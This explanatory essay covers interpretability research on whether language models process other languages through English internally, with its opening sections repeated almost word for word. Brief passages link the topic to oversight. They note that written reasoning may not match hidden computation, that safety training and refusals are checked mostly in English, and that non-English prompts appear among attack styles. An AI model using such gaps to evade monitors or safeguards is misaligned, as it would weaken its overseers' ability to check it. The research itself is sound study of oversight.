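# Do language models reason through an English-like pivot, and what does that mean for oversight?

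## What would it mean for a model to think in English?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, most of it English, yet the models can answer in dozens of languages, including some that make up a tiny share of that text. Researchers and journalists have often explained this by supposing that the models think in English and translate at the last moment.

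Saying that a model "thinks in English" can mean that the notes it writes while working on a problem are in English. It can also be a claim about the numbers inside the network, which are not words, and people use it in that sense for at least two different ideas. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From "fleur" to 花

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations (vertu 德, siège 座, neige 雪, montagne 山) and breaks off in the middle of a fifth pair: `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`. The characters 中文 mean "Chinese" and "fleur" means "flower", so the right continuation is 花. The prompt doesn't ask for a translation, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

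The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, including 花 and "flower". Many words in less common languages have no token of their own, so the model has to build them from several tokens. Of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried, only one had its own token.

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 8,192 in the largest (70 billion). At this stage, "fleur" has the same vector it would have in any other text. The last token in the prompt is an opening quotation mark, and its vector contains nothing about flowers or Chinese.

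Then come the layers, 32 of them in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds something to it:

hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from that position and the ones before it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model has to predict the answer at the quotation mark, so by the final layer the vector there must reflect both the thing to name (a flower) and the language to name it in (Chinese). Attention has to bring in both from earlier in the prompt.

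In the last step, the model multiplies the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, by the final vector at the quotation mark. This gives every token t a score zₜ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ). If the model has worked correctly, 花 gets the highest probability and the model writes it. The model then adds 花 to the end of the prompt and runs through all the layers again to get the next token.

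Between the first step and the last there are only vectors. They have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding at an intermediate layer and see which words come out, a technique called the logit lens.

### Hidden computation and written reasoning

Everything in the "fleur" example is hidden computation, which happens between reading the prompt and writing one token. Many recent models also work through the problem in written sentences before they answer. This is called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

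In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between steps a model takes "in its head" and thinking out loud. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model may first write that Dallas is in Texas, which lets anyone read that step. If it answers "Austin" straight away, any use it made of that fact took place in its layers.

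You can tell whether a model's written reasoning is in English by reading it. Users can also choose the language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving the model an English question and inserting "Okay, the user is asking" in another language, such as German, right after the marker that opens its reasoning. This prefix steers the rest of the reasoning into German, while the final answer is still in English.

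The question, the reasoning and the answer can each be in a different language, and we can't tell from any of them what the hidden computation is like. The model produces each token of that German reasoning in a separate pass through its layers, and each pass might include a detour through English. The written reasoning also affects later hidden computation, since whatever a model writes becomes part of its input. Whether the written reasoning accurately describes the hidden computation is a separate question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises it about Claude, the company's own model, along with the question of which language, if any, Claude uses internally.

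### Why people suspected English

A model with a pivot language would pass content in other languages through that language on its way to an answer. Researchers suspect that English plays this role largely because it dominates the training data. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.70% of that model's training text was English, 0.17% German, 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese. All the identified languages other than English made up less than 2%. The language detector could not identify the remaining 8.38%, some of which was program code. Meta warned that the model might not be suitable for use in other languages.

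Yet the model handled German. One simple explanation is that it learned most of what it can do from English, and learned little from the German text beyond how to convert between German and English. People were already translating prompts into English first, or telling models to reason in English, and often got better answers in other languages that way. This raised the question of whether models also work through English without being told to. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report that assumed they do so for Estonian.

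The percentages make the case look stronger than it is. Llama 2 learned from two trillion tokens, so the 0.17% that was German still comes to 3.4 billion tokens, more than anyone reads in a lifetime. A model might learn a good deal of German directly from that.

Llama 2 is old, but it remains a useful example because developers rarely publish the share of each language in their training data, as *MEXA* (2024) points out. Meta reported that 8% of Llama 3.1's training mix was multilingual text, but *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found no full breakdown by language. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the breakdown for each model by having it generate 100,000 passages with no prompt and counting the languages, assuming that the language mix of a model's output resembles that of its training data. For Llama 2, where they could check, the estimated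 ranking of languages matched Meta's figures fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model).

By this measure, newer models with public weights still lean heavily towards English, much more than Common Crawl, a public web archive that is about 40% English. They also do well in other languages. On a set of school maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 96.0% in English, 86.8% in German and 84.4% in Swahili.

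Researchers call a language high-resource if there is a lot of text in it to train on, and low-resource if there is little, but they sometimes disagree about which languages qualify. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) counts German and Chinese as high-resource for Llama 2 because their shares of the training data, though small, rank near the top of Meta's table. Arabic and Hebrew were each below 0.005% and are not in the table. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, treat Chinese as a lower-resource language in the models they studied. They treat Dutch the same way, except in Aya 23, which was designed to cover 23 languages.

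The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its share of a model's training text. Hindi made up about 0.01% of the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to *All Languages Matter* (2023).

### Four hypotheses

A model that reads and writes German needs some machinery specific to German near its input and output, but how it works in the layers in between is disputed.

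**1. Translation into English and back.** The early layers translate the German content into English, the middle layers process it as they would an English prompt, and the late layers translate the result back into German. Wendler and colleagues describe this as translating and then "restarting" the pass through the network from there. Taken literally, the hypothesis implies that any distinction English words don't make is either lost or carried some other way. For example, German has "Katze" for a cat and "Kater" for a tomcat, while the English word "cat" covers both.

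**2. Shared concepts that lie closer to English.** On this view, the middle layers represent a flower in much the same way whether the prompt uses "fleur", "Blume" or "flower". The representation is not a word in any language, but it is closer to the English word than to the others because the model was trained on so much English text.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a testable prediction. Suppose the prompt is the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", and the next word should be "write" (写). Let h be the vector in a middle layer, and let sim measure how close two vectors are. Wu and colleagues predict that sim(h, "write") > sim(h, "写"), even though the model has to produce 写. They expect h to be closer to the word in whichever language dominated the training text, which is usually but not necessarily English.

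People often treat the first two hypotheses as one. Of the three hypotheses Schut and colleagues work with, the one they call English-centric could cover both. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) treats the two as rival views, and I think they differ in substance.

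## What would it mean for a model to think in English?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, most of it in English, yet the models answer in dozens of languages, including some that make up a tiny share of that text. Researchers and journalists have often explained this by supposing that the models think in English and translate at the end.

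People use "thinking in English" to mean at least three different things. One is that the notes a model writes while working on a problem are in English. The others are about the numbers inside the network, where there are no words. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From "fleur" to 花

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations (vertu 德, siège 座, neige 雪, montagne 山) and breaks off in the middle of a fifth pair: `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`. The characters 中文 mean "Chinese" and "fleur" means "flower", so the right continuation is 花. The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so only the pattern of the examples indicates the task.

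The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, including 花 and "flower". Many words in less common languages have no token of their own, so the model has to write them in pieces. Of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried, only one had its own token.

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 8,192 in the largest (70 billion). At this stage, "fleur" has the same vector it would have in any other text. The last token in the prompt is an opening quotation mark, and its vector contains nothing about flowers or Chinese yet.

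Then come the layers, 32 of them in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds something to it:

hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from that position and the ones before it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the answer at the quotation mark, so by the final layer the vector there must reflect both the concept (a flower) and the output language (Chinese). Attention has to move information about both to that position from earlier in the prompt.

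The last step uses the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final vector at the quotation mark gives every token t a score zₜ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ). If the model gets the answer right, 花 has the highest probability and the model writes it. The model then adds 花 to the end of the prompt and runs through all the layers again to get the next token.

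Between the first step and the last there are only vectors. They have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding partway through and see which words come out, a technique called the logit lens.

### Hidden computation and written reasoning

Everything in the "fleur" example is hidden computation, which happens between the model reading the prompt and writing one token. Many recent models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which they work through the problem in sentences before they answer.

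Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, between steps a model takes "in its head" and thinking out loud. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a model answers "Austin" straight away, any use it made of the fact that Dallas is in Texas happened inside its layers. The model may instead write that Dallas is in Texas before answering, which lets anyone read that step.

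We can tell whether a model's written reasoning is in English by reading it. Users can also choose the language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method in which the user gives the model an English question and inserts "Okay, the user is asking", translated into German, for example, right after the marker that opens its reasoning. The model then writes the rest of its reasoning in German but still gives its final answer in English.

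So a model can reason in a different language from the question and the answer, and we can't tell from any of the three what the hidden computation is like. The model produces each token of that German reasoning in a separate pass through its layers, and each pass might include a detour through English. The written reasoning and the hidden computation are connected, since whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, but the writing could still be an inaccurate account of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises this question about Claude, the company's own model, and also asks which language, if any, Claude uses internally.

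### Why people suspected English

A pivot language is one that a model would pass content from other languages through before answering. The suspicion that English plays this role comes largely from the training data. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports that 89.70% of the model's training text was English, 0.17% German, 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese. Another 8.38% was text whose language the detector could not identify, including some program code. The identified languages other than English made up less than 2% in total. Meta warned that the model might not be suitable for use in other languages.

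Yet it handled German. One simple explanation is that the model learned most of what it can do from English, and learned little more from the German text than how to translate into English and back. People were already getting good answers in other languages by translating prompts into English first or telling a model to reason in English, so it was natural to wonder whether training had taught models to do something similar internally. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report that assumed this was true for Estonian.

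The percentages make the case look stronger than it is. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so 0.17% is still 3.4 billion tokens of German, more than anyone reads in a lifetime. A model might learn a lot of German directly from that much text.

Llama 2 is an old model, but it remains a useful example because developers rarely publish how much of their training data is in each language, as *MEXA* (2024) points out. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported that 8% of the training mix was multilingual text, but *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found no full breakdown by language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the breakdown by having each model generate 100,000 passages with no prompt and counting the languages, assuming that a model's output resembles its training data. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched Meta's published figures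 fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model).

By this measure, newer models with public weights still lean towards English much more than Common Crawl does. About 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is in English. These models also do well in other languages. On a set of school maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 96.0% in English, 86.8% in German and 84.4% in Swahili.

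Researchers call a language high-resource if there is a lot of text in it to train on, and low-resource if there is little, but they draw the line in different places. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) counts German and Chinese as high-resource for Llama 2 because their shares of the training text, though small, are among the largest. Arabic and Hebrew were each below 0.005% and are not in Meta's table. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) treats Chinese as a lower-resource language. It also treats Dutch as lower-resource, except in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. A widely spoken language can still be low-resource. Hindi made up about 0.01% of the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to *All Languages Matter* (2023).

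### Four hypotheses

A model that reads and writes German needs some machinery specific to German near its input and output, so the dispute is about its middle layers.

Under Hypothesis 1, the early layers translate the German content into English, the middle layers work on it as they would on an English prompt, and the late layers translate the result back into German. Wendler and colleagues describe this as translating and then "restarting" the pass through the network. Taken literally, this means that any distinction the English words don't make must be lost or carried some other way. For example, German has "Katze" for a cat and "Kater" for a tomcat, but the English word "cat" covers both.

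Hypothesis 2 is that the middle layers hold shared concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. The model represents a flower in much the same way whether the prompt said "fleur", "Blume" or "flower". This representation is closest to the English word, because so much of the training text was in English, but it is not itself a word in any language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable version of this. Suppose the prompt is the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", and the next word should be "write". Let h be the vector in a middle layer, and let sim measure how close two vectors are. The hypothesis predicts that sim(h, "write") > sim(h, "写"), even though the prompt is Chinese and the model has to produce 写. Wu and colleagues expect the representations to lean towards whichever language dominated the training text, which is usually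 English.

People often conflate the view that a model translates into English with the view that its concepts lean towards English. Schut and colleagues work with three hypotheses, and the one they call English-centric could cover both views. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) treats them as rivals. An English paraphrase would capture what the middle layers contain if the model translates, but if its concepts lean towards English, those layers can hold plenty that no English word expresses.

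Hypothesis 3 keeps the shared concepts and drops the lean. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write down the simplest way for concept and language to be independent, which is a sum:

z(flower, French) = z(flower) + z(French)

The two parts are orthogonal, so either can change without changing the other. The sum alone is also compatible with hypothesis 2, but hypothesis 3 adds that z(flower) is no closer to the English word than to the French or Chinese one.

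Hypothesis 4 is that the model processes each language separately, with what Anthropic calls a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. In a version that Dumas and colleagues consider, a concept is always tied to its language, and the model needs a separate translation circuit for every pair of languages. Ten languages would require 90 circuits, counting each direction, while a model with shared concepts could use just ten ways of putting a concept into words. Separate processing also means that the model had to learn everything it can do in German from German text.

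Researchers can test these ideas by reading words from the middle layers, and by changing an internal state during a run and watching how the output changes. They might copy the state for "book" from one prompt into another prompt about lemons (activation patching), or average the states for "book" from prompts in five languages and insert the average. If concepts are independent of language, the average still represents a book, but if they are tied to language, it should be a muddle that the model can't use. Schut and colleagues also test whether the space leans towards English. If the space is universal, a vector that pushes the output towards some topic should work about equally well whichever language it came from.

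A third approach is to study models trained without English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports training a small model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Such a model can show whether shared concepts need a dominant language, but it can do little to distinguish hypotheses 2 and 3, because it has no dominant language to favour. A model with a dominant language other than English is better suited to that, and *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) examines this case with Japanese.

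| Hypothesis | Words read from middle layers | Interventions | A model trained without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Translation into English and back | English, including small grammatical words | Changing the English version changes the answer in every language | No English stage; another language would have to serve as the pivot |
| 2. Shared concepts, closer to English | English words ahead of their equivalents in other languages | Concepts survive swapping and averaging across languages; English versions may work best | Shared concepts that lean towards the dominant language, if there is one |
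| 3. Shared concepts, no favoured language | A mix of languages, or no clear words | Concepts survive swapping and averaging, equally well from any language | Shared concepts with no lean, even if one language dominates |
| 4. Separate processing | Words in the language of the prompt or the answer | Concepts bring their language with them or fail to transfer; averages are a muddle | Separate processing for each language |

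The first two rows predict mostly the same words, so the words are weak evidence for choosing between them. A model also doesn't have to fit a single row. It could use shared concepts for common nouns but separate mechanisms for each language's grammar, or share concepts among languages that are common in its training data but not with one that is rare.

This matters for oversight because so much of the work is done in English. Overseers read written reasoning, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that a model's written output is usually all they can read. They label features, the recognisable units inside a model, by looking at examples of text that activate them. They also do most safety training in English; for Llama 2, Meta's instructions to the annotators who wrote adversarial prompts listed non-English languages as a style of attack, along with misspelling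 and role play. If languages share concepts, a label or a refusal checked in English has some chance of holding in Swahili. If each language is processed separately, overseers have checked only the English part of the model and know little about the rest. It would be most convenient for them if the model translated into English internally, since its hidden computation would then be in a language they can read.

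## Which words appear when the middle layers are read?

### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding to a vector h from a middle layer:

P = softmax(U · norm(h))

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model always applies just before unembedding, which evens out differences in vector length. A researcher can compute these probabilities for every position and layer. Wendler and colleagues did this for the "fleur" prompt in the smallest Llama 2. At the final quotation mark, the most probable token was 花 in the last layer but "flower" in intermediate layers.

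A reading is roughly the word the model would write if we cut off the remaining layers. The middle layers also hold information that later layers need for other purposes, and the lens shows it only if it raises the score of some token. The model also isn't trained to have its intermediate vectors read this way, so readings from early layers are often nonsense. For that reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which looks at how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

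### English in the middle of Llama 2

A token can belong to more than one language. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by writing prompts with one obvious next word and choosing words that clearly belong to one language. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and whose English translation is also a single token. This gave them 139 words, mostly nouns, for which they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions, such as 花 and "flower", at every layer.

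They used these words in three tasks. The translation prompts follow the "fleur" pattern and go from German, French or Russian into Chinese, so any English in the readings must come from the model. The repetition prompts pair Chinese words with themselves and stop where the model should copy the last one. In the cloze task, the model has to supply a missing word from a description, such as something that grows in gardens and that people give as a present.

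Wendler and colleagues ran the same tests with German, French and Russian answers, most of which Llama 2 has to build from several tokens. Here they counted every token that could begin the right word w:

P(language) = Σ P(t), summed over all tokens t in Start(w)

For "flower", Start(w) includes "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word. This only works if the two languages' words start differently, so pairs such as "photograph" and "photographier" were dropped.

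The results for Chinese were much the same in all three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). On the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word, and rose steeply in the last five layers.

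For the 70-billion-parameter model they divided the 80 layers into three phases, using two more measurements:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Language on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy, −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t), measures how spread out the probabilities are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to random. Two equally likely words would give one bit, and four would give two bits.

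Token energy measures how much of a vector has to do with the next word at all. If uₜ is the row of U for token t, then

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(h, uₜ) over all t) / (mean of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs s, t)

On this scale, a typical token's own vector is at about 100%, while the vectors in layers 41–70 are at about 20%. This means they point mostly in directions that have little effect on the token scores. The lens's confident English reading in these layers comes from a small part of what each vector contains.

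In Wendler and colleagues' explanation of the three phases, the early layers combine tokens into words and build a better representation of the input. The middle layers work in a "concept space", and the last ten layers turn a concept into a word in the required language and discard whatever isn't needed for that. On this account, English appears in the middle because the concepts lie closer to English words, as in hypothesis 2.

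Suppose, as a toy example, that a middle-layer vector contains only a language-neutral flower concept of strength 10. The unembedding row for "flower" has a component of 1.0 in that direction, and the row for 花 has 0.7, so their scores are 10 and 7. If these were the only two words, softmax would give "flower" 95% and 花 5%. The lens can therefore show overwhelmingly English output even when the vector contains no English, because the English word matches the concept slightly better.

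Wendler and colleagues conclude that English could still count as Llama 2's pivot language, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They prefer this interpretation to hypothesis 1.

The low token energy is weaker support for this than it may seem, because it shows that the middle layers hold a lot besides the next word, but not what that is. A model that translated into English would also have to keep track of the context and the language of the answer, and its token energy might be just as low. Another of their results doesn't quite fit the idea that the middle layers hold pure concepts. When they mapped the readings for German-to-Chinese translation, the path through the layers passed through a whole cluster of English words before it reached the Chinese ones. They take this to mean that a middle-layer vector raises the probability of English in general, as well as that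 of the right English word, whereas a pure concept of a flower should raise the probability only of words to do with flowers.

The results differed in the repetition task, where the model only had to copy a word. In German, French and Russian, the probability of the English word still rose first, though less clearly. In Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one from the start. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. A model that has a token for a word might be able to copy it without going through the concept.

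Their own test of Estonian is hard to reconcile with this. Llama 2 has to build nearly all Estonian words from several tokens, so Estonian should have shown the strongest detour through English. Instead it behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word already more probable than the English one in the intermediate layers. Translation into Estonian showed the usual pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model never got the Estonian cloze task right, though the correct Estonian word had slightly more than zero probability in the intermediate layers, where the readings were in English.

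The researchers also tested Mistral-7B, which is from a different developer, and got results similar to those for Llama 2. All of these results are for single, mostly concrete words in very simple prompts.

### Nouns, verbs and small words

Schut and colleagues studied ordinary sentences, which can continue in many ways. They had four models each write 720 sentences from short openings. Given "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), Llama-3.1-70B continued in French about the calm water of a lake and the sun. English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote the French. No English counterpart appeared there for "du" or "le".

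To count how often models routed words through English, the researchers gave GPT-4o each word a model had written, its context, and the English words the lens had found. GPT-4o picked the closest English word and graded the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). A grade of 4 or 5 counted as routing through English. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

All four models often routed nouns and verbs through English. Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B rarely did so with prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. This is some evidence against the literal form of hypothesis 1, which predicts English for small grammatical words too. But these words are also harder to match between languages. French "du", for example, translates to "of the", which a lens that shows single tokens can't display.

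The overall rate depended a lot on the model. For Mandarin, Schut and colleagues counted the following shares of words as routed through English:

| Model | Languages in training, as Schut and colleagues list them | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order fits the idea that models that learn from more languages rely less on English. The pattern doesn't hold within a single model, though. Llama-3.1-70B officially supports French and German but not Dutch or Mandarin, and its rates were 57% for French, 58% for German, 51% for Dutch and 55% for Mandarin. If models routed more words through English when they had less training text in a language, Dutch and Mandarin should have had the highest rates. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route more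 through English because they have less room for separate representations. Size can't fully explain the differences either, since Aya-23-35B has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and a lower rate.

These percentages don't measure how much of a model's processing is in English. The grading was generous. In the examples given to GPT-4o as a guide, English "how" counts as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). The method also looked only for English words, so it could not detect a pivot through another language, such as German. Sometimes the English word belongs elsewhere in the sentence. In one Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before Llama-3.1-70B wrote "kweken" (to grow).

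Words that two languages spell the same way, which Schut and colleagues call homographs, are a further problem. If a model is about to write "water" in Dutch and the lens shows "water", nobody can tell whether this is the English word or the Dutch one appearing early. Of the 75 words in their comparison, 14 are the same in English and Dutch, and about as many are the same in English and French ("animal", "menu", "taxi"). They list none for German, although "Hand" and "Taxi" differ from the English only in the capital letter. Their charts shade the part of each bar that homographs could explain. Mandarin has no homographs with English, so the Mandarin rates are the most trustworthy.

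Pieces of words are even more ambiguous than whole words. *LinguaMap* (2026) deals with this by taking the top token at every position of a generated text, joining the pieces from each layer into words, and running a language detector on those words. This helps with fragments, but words spelled the same in two languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, are still ambiguous. Chinese and Japanese can also be hard to tell apart because they share many characters. Latin letters don't always indicate English, either. *The Latin Substrate* reports pieces of romanised words in the late layers. These are words from languages with other scripts, spelled in Latin letters, as "hua" would be for 花.

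Schut and colleagues also found a surprising amount of obscenity when reading the middle layers. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a harmless Dutch sentence about a girl shopping and chatting with her friends, Dutch sexual terms appeared in the readings, though not in the output. They put the frequency of explicit words in this model at 18.35% for Dutch and 6.25% for English, and suggest that the reason may be safety training, which covered English, French and German but not Dutch. The other languages fit this explanation poorly, since Mandarin also had no safety training but its frequency was 7.19%, below both German (8.13%) and French (11.25%).

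### Models with less English in their training

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, then changing the training text should change the readings. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2; Swallow, a Llama 2 model that its developers trained further on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

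The experimenters used the same tasks as Wendler and colleagues, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Most Japanese words take several tokens, so they calculated the probability of whole words rather than single tokens. They read the probability p₁ of a word's first token at a given layer, added that token to the prompt, read the probability p₂ of the second token at the same layer, and so on, then multiplied the results to get p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. They left out words written identically in Chinese and Japanese.

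| Model | Training text | Middle layers, Japanese answers | Middle layers, French or Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.70% English, 0.10% Japanese | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, plus 100 billion tokens (90% Japanese, 10% English) | English and Japanese | Both, usually with English ahead |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens (50% English, 50% Japanese) | Mostly Japanese | Japanese ahead for Chinese, English ahead for French |

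So the middle layers don't have to favor English. Swallow began as Llama 2, and further training on 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of Llama 2's original amount, was enough to bring Japanese into its middle layers. In LLM-jp, neither of its languages dominates overall, and the middle layers favored whichever was more closely related to the language of the answer. Swallow didn't consistently follow this pattern. Japanese was stronger when Swallow translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese, and the experimenters could only guess at the reason.

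They also tried questions whose answer depends on the country. When they asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, all three models correctly answered April. But Llama 2's middle layers had "nine" and "September", which is when American schools start, and the Japanese answer took over only in the last layers. In Swallow, 九 (nine) appeared at the top just once, at layer 36 of 40, and in LLM-jp it didn't stand out at all. This is only one example from a small set of questions, but the word lists can only show the same answer in two languages, such as "flower" and 花, whereas "September" is a different and wrong answer. The lean towards English may therefore bring American assumptions with it. The example also shows that what someone monitoring a model reads in its middle layers can differ from what the model ends up saying.

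*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which the company Cohere built to be multilingual, with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama 2 model with extra training in Chinese. The tests cover 54 translation tasks in 13 languages, and synonyms of the right word count as well as the word itself.

When the models translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20–27 of Aya-23, including Japanese, which had no part in the task. English was strongest in Llama-3.1-8B until the final layers, and Chinese was strongest through most of the layers in Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Across all tasks, Aya-23's readings differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages. But English was still the strongest language in Aya-23, so Trinley and colleagues see only partial support for their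 idea that the model works through several languages at once.

The English-to-Chinese example may overstate the importance of English, because the prompt is partly in English and the readings could simply reflect the word the model has just read. Wendler and colleagues avoided this by translating from other languages. However, Trinley and colleagues found that the target language mattered more than the source language. Being the target language made a significant difference to a language's readings for 12 of the 13 languages, while being the source language did so for 7. This makes sense because the method estimates what the model is about to write.

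All these models had some English in their training. Experiments with models that had none rely on other methods, such as tracing circuits.

### What newer models show

The models discussed so far date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, several groups applied the logit lens to newer models and got less uniform results than those for Llama 2.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, studied 12 models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated the translation, repetition and cloze tasks on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, a Swiss model designed for many languages. In translations between languages other than English, the English word competed strongly with the word in the target language in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, where the target word also took the lead earlier. Models in which the English word competed less did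 better on a test of exam questions in 44 languages (Llama 2 answered 27.7% correctly, Aya-23 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%).

Bayazit and colleagues also expected that training a raw model to be an assistant would push it towards English, because the examples developers use for this are often less multilingual than the original training text. But assistant versions of models including Llama 3.1 and Apertus gave much the same readings as the raw versions. All of these results call for caution, because the plain logit lens showed more English than the other methods the researchers tried on the same models.

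In *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026), Qian and Scherrer looked for function words, which Schut and colleagues had seldom found in English. They had Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, translate whole sentences, and took readings at the last token of the prompt, just before the first word of the translation. They added up the probability of all function words that exist only in English, rather than looking for one right answer.

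In translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, these words had a combined probability of 1.2% at layer 16, which rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. The target language can also appear late. In translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed between 5% and 10% up to layer 23, then jumped to 38% at layer 24 and reached 97% by layer 33.

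This result may not contradict Schut and colleagues or support hypothesis 1, even though it appears to, because the two studies measured different things. Many sentences begin with a word like "the" or "in", so a function word is often the right first prediction. The source sentences were also in English, so the model may have been about to copy the first word rather than translate. Qian and Scherrer interpret the peak as a default, in which the model prepares to write English until later layers settle on another language. Repeating the measurement on translations from, say, Chinese into Russian would be more informative, because any English would then have to come from the model.

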